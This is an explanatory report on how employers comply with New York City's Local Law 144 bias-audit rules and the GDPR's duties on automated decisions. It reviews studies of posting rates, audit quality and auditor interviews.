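# Compliance with early AI laws: what studies found and what they imply for enforcement

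## The early laws and what they require

New York City's Local Law 144 and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) were among the first binding laws on automated decisions about people. Local Law 144 covers only software used to screen job applicants and employees up for promotion. The GDPR is a general law on personal data that has applied since May 2018, and a few of its articles deal with high-risk processing and with decisions made without human involvement. Both laws work largely by requiring organisations to produce paperwork, whether an audit, a notice, a risk assessment or an answer to a request. Researchers and official auditors have checked how often organisations do so, and their results depend heavily on who bears each duty and who decides whether it applies.

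### Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) passed the City Council on 10 November 2021 and became law without the mayor's signature. It applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). An AEDT is software, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that issues a score, classification or recommendation which an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement. The definition excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters.

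Before an employer or employment agency uses an AEDT for a job in the city, an independent auditor must have carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A candidate who asks in writing can learn what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

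The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes the detailed rules and enforces the law. In its published answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP makes the employer responsible for the audit, not the vendor that built the tool. In the terms of later AI laws, the employer is the deployer (the organisation that uses a system) and the vendor is the provider (the organisation that builds and supplies it). A vendor may arrange an audit for its customers, but each customer remains responsible for having one. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of employers' compliance, notes that most employers lease their tools, so neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the model's inner workings or training data.

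Local Law 144 took effect on 1 January 2023, before DCWP had finished the rules. The agency published drafts in September and December 2022 and held a public hearing on each. When it announced the final version on 6 April 2023, it postponed the start of enforcement from 15 April to 5 July. This was the second postponement, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law* (2023). DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists no amendment since. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), expects that the law would survive the most comprehensive federal AI bill now in draft, which preserves state authority over the use of AI in employment.

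#### Which tools count

The words "substantially assist or replace" decide which tools are in scope, meaning that the law covers them and its duties apply. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives those words a narrow meaning. A tool is in scope only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output and considers no other factor;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other; or
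- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants on a résumé score, a work sample and an interview. The law covers the scoring software if the résumé score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each. If all three count equally, the law does not cover the software unless the employer also uses it to overrule other conclusions.

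The research institute Data & Society had objected to a draft of the rule on this ground in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It argued that the council meant to cover every tool that substantially assists human judgement, while the draft appeared to cover only tools that replace it entirely or predominantly. The adopted test has the same weakness. Few employers let software make the final choice, and an employer can change a tool's legal status by describing its hiring process differently. Because employers decide privately whether the law covers their tools, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

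Other limits are easier to apply. The job must be linked to an office in the city, or the employment agency must be located there. The duties begin only when someone has applied for a specific position, so an employer does not need an audit to use software to search a résumé bank or invite applications.

#### How the bias audit works

A bias audit consists mostly of arithmetic. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor takes each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, and divides the number of people selected by the number who applied. The result is the group's selection rate. The auditor then calculates an impact ratio for every group:

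*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The ratio for men, the most selected group, is 1.

Some tools score candidates without selecting any. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This "scoring rate" replaces the selection rate in the formula. The measure is coarse because an employer may set its real cut-off far from the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of scorers could publish a ratio close to 1 for women even though hardly any women reach the top tenth.

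In a small group, a single selection can change the impact ratio substantially. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The rule allows an auditor to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason, the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

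The data should come from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on figures pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. DCWP does not require those employers to have been filling the same kind of job, so a pooled ratio can differ a good deal from the ratio at any one company. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no standards. The agency does not keep a list of approved auditors. It requires only that the auditor had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and does not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

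#### No minimum score

Under federal guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8, meaning a selection rate less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding what to look into, and a low ratio does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's example audit, for an imaginary tool that scores "culture fit", includes ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. Local Law 144 allows an employer with those results to publish them and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

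The federal basis of the four-fifths rule weakened in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. The US Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent its own rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

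New York's formula is in the city's own rules, so these changes do not repeal it. A separate proposal the EEOC (2026) made in July could affect it more directly. The proposal would end the EEO-1 report, a federal count of employees by sex and race that Local Law 144 uses to define its audit categories. If it becomes final, the city may have to define the categories itself.

#### Penalties

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and any others on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later violation. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit or a posted summary counts as a new violation, and a failure to notify a candidate counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one $1,500 violation a day, but they add that the statute does not settle whether violations are counted by system, applicant or job posting. For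 an employer with an unfavourable ratio, publishing the audit might also invite a discrimination suit, which can cost much more than the fine. DCWP has relied on complaints to find violations, although the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects the agency to enforce more aggressively in general.

### The GDPR

The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Companies that screen applicants, banks that score borrowers and ministries that check benefit claims are all controllers. Four of the GDPR's articles matter most for research on automated decisions.

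Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before a controller begins processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. This written document must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to reduce those risks. The controller initially decides whether the risk is high enough to require a DPIA, much as a New York employer decides whether its tool is in scope. The controller has no duty to publish the DPIA.

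Under Article 36, a controller must consult the data protection regulator before it starts the processing if a DPIA shows that the risk would remain high despite the controller's measures. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend that period by six weeks. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. A controller that concludes that its safeguards reduce the risk enough does not have to consult the regulator.

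Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan or a job. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Because of the word "solely", a decision might appear to fall outside the article if a human approves every recommendation without reading it. DCWP's three-part test raises the same difficulty. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

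Under Article 15, anyone can ask a controller what personal data it holds about them. If the controller makes decisions that Article 22 covers, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain their likely consequences. It normally has one month to reply.

The maximum fines are much higher than New York's. A breach of the duties on DPIAs or prior consultation can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of Article 15 or 22, the limits are €20 million and 4%.

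#### Recent reforms

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR. The first compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the restructuring of that article, according to the digital rights network EDRi in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU (2026) was still preparing to discuss a revised text on 27 May. By June, negotiators had provisionally agreed on the separate AI part of the package, which had "diverged sharply" from the part containing the GDPR changes, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The GDPR changes were still a proposal, and the four duties stood as described above.

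The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with more permissive rules. A controller may make significant decisions by automated means on most legal grounds, as long as it informs the person and allows them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The Act leaves the DPIA duty in place.

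### Three meanings of compliance

Asking whether an organisation complies with these laws can mean asking whether a document exists, whether it is adequate, or whether the law changed what the organisation does. A study can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

Existence sounds the simplest to check, but the laws differ in how much they let outsiders see.

| Duty | What the organisation must produce | Who can normally see it |
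|---|---|---|
| Bias audit (Local Law 144) | A yearly audit, with a summary on its website | Anyone |
| Notice to candidates (Local Law 144) | A notice ten business days before use | Anyone, if it is on the website or in the job posting; only the candidate, if it goes by post or email |
| DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | A written risk assessment | The organisation, and the regulator on request |
| Prior consultation (GDPR, Article 36) | A submission to the regulator | The organisation and the regulator |
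| Limits on automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Safeguards such as human review, with no single document | The people affected, in part |
| Information about logic (GDPR, Article 15) | An answer to a personal request | The person who asked |

These differences largely explain why researchers search websites in New York but rely on surveys, interviews and test requests in Europe.

To judge whether a document is adequate, someone has to compare it with what the law requires. An audit summary may omit the number of people whose sex or race was unknown, or use test data without explaining why. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) may describe the software at length and barely mention the people it affects. The reader also needs knowledge of the system, which outsiders rarely have.

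Changes in behaviour are the hardest to establish, and the documents are a poor guide to them. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.58 every year and changes nothing can comply fully with Local Law 144. Another employer might abandon its screening software to avoid the audit, so the law would have changed its behaviour without producing an audit. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know which employers used which tools before and after July 2023, and how each group of applicants fared. Wright and colleagues conclude that without this information, researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced or increased employment discrimination.

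## Searching employers' websites for the required documents

Anyone can check whether employers have posted the audit summaries that Local Law 144 requires. Wright and colleagues did so in autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement began, and found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers. The posting rate, the share of all employers checked that had published the document, was about 5%. This is not a compliance rate, because many of the 391 employers may have had nothing to publish, and the researchers could not tell which ones.

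### The sample and the search

In a pilot, the researchers found 19 audit reports within a month of the start of enforcement. Employers had posted 14, and the other five came from software vendors, which have no duties under the law.

The sample for the main study came largely from the careers office of Cornell University, where several of the researchers worked. The researchers started with 568 employers that had hired Cornell graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022. An employer qualified if it had hired a communication or information science student, or at least two students in any subject. The researchers also included the employers from their pilot and from a published ranking of the top 100 internship providers in the country. They then removed businesses with no presence in the United States and those in states far from New York. This left 511 employers, from which they drew 391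 at random.

The searchers were 155 students in a large Cornell lecture course, who took part for extra credit. After an hour of training, they looked for audit reports and candidate notices as a job seeker might, on each employer's website and on its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, the longest the researchers thought a dedicated applicant might reasonably spend. To protect the students from adverse consequences, the researchers did not have them apply for jobs.

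The students worked in two stages between 24 October and 9 November 2023. In the first, each student searched for one employer's documents, and two students covered each employer. In the second, each student searched for three more employers' documents, with less overlap between students. The students therefore made at most 620 searches, or about 1.6 per employer, so many employers probably had only one searcher.

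To miss as little as possible, the researchers told students to record anything that might relate to the law. The researchers then reviewed the screenshots and links, went back to the websites where necessary, and discarded records that did not qualify. Only 31% of the records that students had marked as possible audit reports were audit reports.

This review could remove false finds but not recover documents that the students had overlooked. To find those, the team emailed the employers in two rounds and invited them to correct any errors. In the second round, from 19 December to 10 January, it sent 387 emails. Only 26 employers completed the survey, a response rate of about 7%, and another 15 replied in some other way. Through the replies, the team found two audit reports it had not seen before.

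### What the employers had posted

| Employers | Number checked | Audit report found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The first row is the most useful, because the law applies to jobs linked to the city and because notices usually accompany a job listing. None of the audit reports came from an employment agency, although the law covers agencies too. The 18 employers posted only 13 different reports, because some that used the same vendor's tool posted the same document.

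Only 11 employers had published both an audit report and a notice that met the researchers' reading of the law. By subtraction, seven others had posted only an audit and two only a notice. Wright and colleagues take this as a sign of incomplete compliance even among employers that accept the law covers them. The evidence for that is thin, because at least three of the seven had no open jobs in the city at the time, and the others may have sent their notices by post or email, as the law allows. The two employers with a notice but no audit are harder to excuse, unless the students overlooked the audits.

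Of the 26 employers that completed the survey, 23 answered that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. The other three said it applied in some way, and two of these supplied the audit reports that the students had missed. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. These answers are unverified and come from a small minority, and an employer in breach of the law had good reason to ignore the survey email.

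### How hard the documents are to find

The City Council expected job seekers to use these documents to decide whether to apply, so ordinary applicants need to be able to find them. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, and often ran out of the 30 minutes they were given. At 30 minutes per employer, someone considering 20 employers would spend ten hours searching before applying to any of them.

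Employers had put the documents in very different places, including the website footer, a careers FAQ, a drop-down menu and a downloadable PDF. DCWP's rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place in the employment section of the website. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the published audits, found that employers interpreted this requirement differently and sometimes disregarded it.

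Large employers also publish many similar documents, so the students had to pick out the bias audits from privacy notices, financial audits, diversity reports and studies of pay gaps. One student spent a long time on the website of a company that claimed to value diversity and to minimise unconscious bias, but found nothing about its hiring software.

On some pages that looked like notices, employers instead told applicants that they did not use automated tools, or that they did not rely on them alone. A tool is not exempt from the law merely because the employer does not rely on it alone. Another employer posted a full bias audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software was not an AEDT.

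Even an applicant who found the right page would have learned little from it. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool collected, and none of the audit reports explained its figures well enough to help applicants decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the documents. The students were trained and knew what to look for, so most applicants would probably do worse.

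### Null compliance

Under null compliance, a missing document could have several explanations. Wright and colleagues list seven, and the right-hand column below shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

| Possible reason | Would it be a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use an AEDT | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses screening software but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
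| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It has posted the document somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

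More than one of these reasons applied in 2023 and 2024. Most employers that answered the survey gave the first or third reason, though their answers do not always show which. Auditors told another group of researchers about clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, which is the fifth reason. The two reports received by email are examples of the seventh.

The first reason also covers employers that gave up their tools because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, had heard from people who stopped using AI in hiring altogether. Someone searching these employers' websites could not tell them apart from an employer that is hiding an unfavourable result.

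For this reason, Wright and colleagues do not accuse any individual employer of a violation or say what percentage of employers comply. But Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University and author of a book on hiring algorithms, told Columbia News Service that the small number of published audits probably indicates a low compliance rate. She may be right, but that depends on how many employers the law covers.

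### What a 5% posting rate could mean

Three quantities determine the posting rate:

*posting rate = share of employers in scope × share of those that post × chance of finding the post*

A policymaker would want to know the middle term, which is the compliance rate for posting audits. It equals the posting rate divided by the product of the other two terms. Among employers with open jobs in New York City, the posting rate was 14/267, or 5.2%. If a student had a 0.8 chance of finding a posted audit and 10% of the employers were in scope, the compliance rate would be 14/267 ÷ (0.10 × 0.8), or about 66%. With the same chance of finding an audit but 80% of the employers in scope, it would be about 8%.

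The table below adds two values in between, and shows what happens if the chance of finding a posted audit was only 0.5.

| Share of employers in scope | Compliance if the chance of finding a post is 0.8 | Compliance if the chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | Impossible (above 100%) |
| 25% | 26% | 42% |
| 50% | 13% | 21% |
| 80% | 8% | 13% |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody has measured either of the quantities the calculation assumes. The same search result could occur whether most covered employers obey the law or almost all of them ignore it. The entry marked impossible shows that if students found only half of the posted audits, at least 10.5% of the employers must have been in scope. Otherwise, there would have been too few covered employers to account for the 14 reports.

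The evidence on the share of employers in scope is mixed. Only three of the 26 employers in the survey, or 12%, accepted that the law applied to them. If they are all correct, the sample would be near the top row of the table. But the employers that answered may be unlike the rest, and their view of the law's scope may be too narrow. Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, while they found audits for about 2% of those companies. This gap does not measure non-compliance, because tracking software often includes automated scoring but a company can use it in ways that the law does not cover. Some of the companies may also have had no jobs in New York City to fill.

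The chance of finding a post may also be lower than 0.8. The students had missed both of the audits that employers supplied by email, though two cases are too few to produce a new estimate.

The formula also does not account for employers that post an audit without being in scope, which Wright and colleagues call over-compliance. They suggest that an employer may publish out of caution when the scope of a new law is unclear, or to gain a better reputation than its competitors. Auditors also have an interest in selling their services to companies that do not need them. If four of the 14 employers had posted voluntarily, the 66% in the first row would fall to about 47%.

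Such employers are hard to identify. For example, the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) has posted the results of a bias audit completed on 21 May 2026, but on the same page it reserves the right to argue that its use of the tool does not make the tool an AEDT under Local Law 144. An outsider cannot tell whether PwC is a covered employer that complied or an uncovered one that volunteered.

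### Limits of the sample

Because the sample contained more than three-quarters of the employers on the list, chance in which employers were sampled had little effect on the posting rate. The make-up of the list matters more, because employers that recruit at Cornell tend to offer professional jobs that require a degree. Wright and colleagues warn that the use of automated tools, and openness about them, may differ in other parts of the job market. The study therefore provides little evidence about employers that mainly hire shop, warehouse or restaurant staff.

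The list also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in the pilot, which probably raised the posting rate. If all 14 of those employers were on the final list, a random draw of 391 employers from 511 would include about 11 of them on average. If those 11 still had their audits online, they would account for more than half of the 18 that the study found. Without them, the posting rate would be about 7 in 380, or 2%.

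This lower figure is rough and probably too low. Some of the pilot employers would have been on the list anyway because they hire Cornell graduates, so leaving them out removes audits that the search would have found without the pilot. The researchers do not report how many of the pilot employers were in the sample. For employers chosen without regard to whether they had posted an audit, a rate between 2% and 5% seems more likely than 5% itself.

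The 13 notices include only those that employers displayed publicly. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants, and the study cannot show how many employers sent them.

The study covers the law's first months, when independent bias auditing was a new industry. Some employers may still have been looking for an auditor, and others may have been waiting to see whether DCWP would enforce the law.

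### Later counts

Other searches have tried to find every published audit instead of checking a fixed list of employers. This avoids the problems of the Cornell sample, but it produces only minimum counts, with no denominator for calculating a posting rate.

The counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. About two months after enforcement began, *NYC AI Audit Law*, by the trade journalist Fleischer-Black, reported five companies with public results. It drew on tips from lawyers and auditors as well as the journal's own searches. A month earlier, the Cornell pilot had found audits from 14 employers. Columbia News Service reported that by September 2024 a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which had later taken them down.

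Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They looked through careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, and refined their search terms as they learned how employers worded the documents. They also searched auditors' websites, where one audit often led them to several others. They found 44 audit reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors rather than employers.

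This method would find more than a student could in 30 minutes, but it does not reproduce the experience of a job seeker, who would have no reason to look on an auditor's website. DCWP had no public collection of audits.

The longer search also showed that published audits do not always stay available. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they left it out of their data. A check on a single day can therefore miss an audit that an employer published the year before.

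Gerchick and colleagues came closer to measuring compliance than a single search can, because they followed the same reports over time. They had 25 audit reports from 2023 and found a 2024 successor for 13 of them. The organisations had all published an audit once, so they were more likely than those in the Cornell sample to have used a tool the law covers. The researchers interpreted the result as a sign of mixed adherence to the yearly requirement.

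Even in this group, a missing report does not prove a violation. An employer might have stopped using the tool, and some of the organisations were vendors with no duty to publish. An audit from late 2023 could also still have been valid when the search ended in early November 2024. The 52% renewal rate should be treated as a minimum for this small group and cannot be applied to employers that have never posted an audit.

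These counts come from a period when the city had taken no known enforcement action under the law. WilmerHale reported in November 2026 that DCWP had since gained funding, staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advised companies to inventory the automated employment tools they use. Employers that ignored the law in 2023 may now have more reason to post an audit or stop using the tools, so the autumn 2023 figures may not describe their behaviour today.

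## What the published bias audits contain and what auditors say

A job seeker who finds a bias audit may still learn little about how the employer's software treats applicants. Gerchick and colleagues examined the audit reports they had found by early November 2024 and judged them inadequate for evaluating potential bias. Only a few of the problems appeared to violate Local Law 144. Interviews with auditors help explain why most arose in audits that followed the rules.

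### The reports and what they left out

Many of the 44 reports covered several tools or jobs. The researchers counted each combination of tool and job separately, which gave 116 audits of tools from 22 vendors. None dealt only with promotion, although the law applies to promotion as well as hiring. Eleven firms did the audits, most often Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group, each with 20% of the reports, and BABL AI, with 16%. The reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and those companies had chosen to publish, so the reports cannot show how hiring software performs in general.

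In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool. Employers must post this date, but the figure probably overstates the number of breaches because an employer could have put the date elsewhere on its website, and some of the reports came from vendors, which have no duty to post anything. The researchers also could not identify the job in 62% of audits or the auditor in 3.4%, though the law does not explicitly require this information.

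Several tables also contained selection rates that did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who had applied. Rounding could explain only some of these discrepancies. Gerchick and colleagues recorded the figures as published because correcting them would have meant guessing which number was wrong.

Of the 25 reports from 2023, 13 had a successor in 2024, and the researchers compared each pair. Almost all the later reports had the same auditor and type of data as the earlier ones. Some appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report, so they added no evidence about how the tool had performed since. Others used newer data, sometimes mixed with the old. Few reports gave a version number or otherwise indicated whether the vendor had changed the tool, so a reader could not tell whether a higher impact ratio came from better software or different data.

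### Test data, pooled data and duplicates

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool. Another 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source for the remaining 9%.

Test data can make an audit meaningless. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a Python function that returns random numbers. If all groups' scores come from the same random range, about half of each group will score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 regardless of how the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

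Historical data can also be uninformative, because the law lets employers rely on figures pooled from several companies. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reproduces an audit that the firm ConductorAI prepared for the broadcaster NBC. The audit covers more than four million applicants, which suggests that most of them had applied to other companies. The ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring at NBC.

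Some results also appeared more than once without explanation, which the researchers call "silent duplicates". Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. DCI carried out all the audits with silent duplicates. Pooling could be a lawful reason for the repetition, but the 116 audits are still not all independent measurements.

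### Impact ratios above 1

Under DCWP's formula, the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so an impact ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1, which means the auditor divided by another group's rate.

This choice can move other groups across the four-fifths threshold. Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants in the largest group, 40% in a second group and 60% in a third, which makes up 1% of applicants. Dividing by the highest rate gives the second group a ratio of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. If the auditor ignores the smallest group when choosing the comparator, the second group's ratio rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80, and the smallest group's ratio is 1.2.

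One audit, posted by ZoomInfo, appeared to do this with groups that made up less than 2% of the data. The approach may be reasonable, since DCWP allows auditors to leave such groups out of the calculations. Almost all the other ratios above 1 came from DCI's audits of HireVue tools for the four employers with duplicated results. DCI described a method of combining data that sometimes led it to compare against a group other than the most selected one.

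The 54% figure therefore reflects one auditor's method more than a widespread error. It also implies that DCI's reports, a fifth of the total, contained about half or more of the audits, so any percentage that Gerchick and colleagues calculated per audit gives DCI's practices a lot of weight.

The testing company HackerRank had published audits of two tools, one for detecting plagiarism and one for analysing images. Being "selected" by these tools is bad for the candidate, so a high selection rate for a group would be a warning sign. The researchers therefore left both tools out of their analysis of impact ratios.

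### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those with complete information. The law requires the summary to say how many applicants had missing information, but the auditor excludes them from the impact ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much these people could change the results. For a given group, let a_app be the number of known applicants, a_sel the number of them selected, and x the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

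a_sel ÷ (a_app + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a_sel + x) ÷ (a_app + x)

The lower limit is a group's selection rate if the tool rejected every unknown applicant, and the upper limit is its rate if the tool selected all of them. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and another 30 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.8. The table shows how much the ratio could change if all 30 were women, or if half were, as among the applicants who stated their sex.

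| Assumption about the 30 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 40/130 = 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All women, all selected | 70/130 = 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 15 women, none selected | 40/115 = 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 15 women, all selected | 55/115 = 0.48 | 0.96 |

The published 0.8 could therefore reflect anything from a large disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. The calculation keeps the men's rate at 0.5, as the researchers did with their comparison groups. If the unknown applicants could also change the men's rate, the range would widen only slightly in this example, to between 0.61 and 1.10.

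In the audits that gave the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown, 70% of impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8 when the researchers assigned all of those applicants to the group whose ratio they were calculating. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest. Based on earlier research on demographic data, they thought the second assumption was unlikely to hold. They acknowledged that the first was also unlikely, and chose it partly because it was simpler to explain.

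Both percentages show how often the missing data could hide a low ratio. They count the worst case, in which the tool rejected every unknown member of the group, and include any ratio that was already below 0.8 as published. They are not estimates of how many tools disadvantage a group.

Missing data can change a small group's ratio much more than a large group's. Under the first assumption, a published ratio of 0.9 could fall below 0.8 once the unknown applicants exceed 12.5% of the number of known applicants in the group. In the NBC audit, the table by sex covers 143,125 more applicants than the table by race, so at least that many probably did not give their race. If they were all white, the published ratio of 0.90 for white applicants could fall only to about 0.82. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders had the same published ratio but only 14,904 known applicants, so their ratio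 could be anywhere from below 0.1 to about 1.9.

Some companies drew confident conclusions despite these gaps. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where information was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. A vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another company showed its results on a green, yellow and red dashboard, where every result was green and came from test data.

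### How often ratios fell below 0.8

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, fell below the four-fifths threshold. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits rather than ratios, and found at least one ratio below the threshold in 53% of the published audits they studied.

| | Wright and colleagues | Gerchick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Individual impact ratios | Audits with at least one ratio below 0.8 |
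| Sample | 13 different reports from employers, found in the law's first months | 116 audits from employers and vendors, up to November 2024 |
| Repeated results | Counted each identical report once | Some results appear in several audits |
| Result | 9 of 386 (2.3%) | 53% |

The different units explain much of the gap. An audit with every category contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. But the ratios in an audit are related and many audits omit small groups, so the different units probably explain less of the gap than this calculation suggests.

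The results of Wright and colleagues could also match the 53% directly. Their nine low ratios could have come from as few as one of the 13 reports or as many as nine, so the share of reports with a low ratio could have been between 8% and 69%.

The samples differed too. The later study included another year of audits and gave heavy weight to DCI's reports. Some of those reports repeated the same results, so a single low ratio in a shared analysis could count against several audits. The published figures do not show how much each difference contributed.

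The later study found low ratios only in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not in comparisons of men with women overall. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each audit's sex, race and combined tables as separate sets of results, and found a low ratio in 23% of them. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool had selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the white group's rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

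A low ratio may also be due to chance, especially in a small group. If a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of being selected, a group of 20 people has about a 13% chance of a ratio below 0.8 when measured against a large comparison group. An audit with several small groups can easily include one low ratio even if the tool treats everyone alike. The 2.3% figure is more useful for judging how often a particular group did badly, and the 53% figure for judging how many audits would give a regulator a reason to investigate.

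### Interviews with auditors

The published reports do not show how auditors obtained their data or which audits were never published. To find out, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people (16 according to the 2024 preprint) for *Auditing Work* (2024) between July 2023 and January 2024. They sent 42 invitations to auditors they had found through published audits, their own contacts and interviewees' recommendations. Eleven of the 17 carried out audits. The others included advisers, a certifier of audits and people with experience at hiring platforms.

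Interviews like these can show that a practice exists and how it came about, but not how common it is. Three organisations had two interviewees each, so the 17 people represent at most 14 organisations or consultants. Some auditors with published reports declined to take part. The list of participants who agreed to be named includes Holistic AI and BABL AI but not DCI, which may have taken part anonymously, as some participants did.

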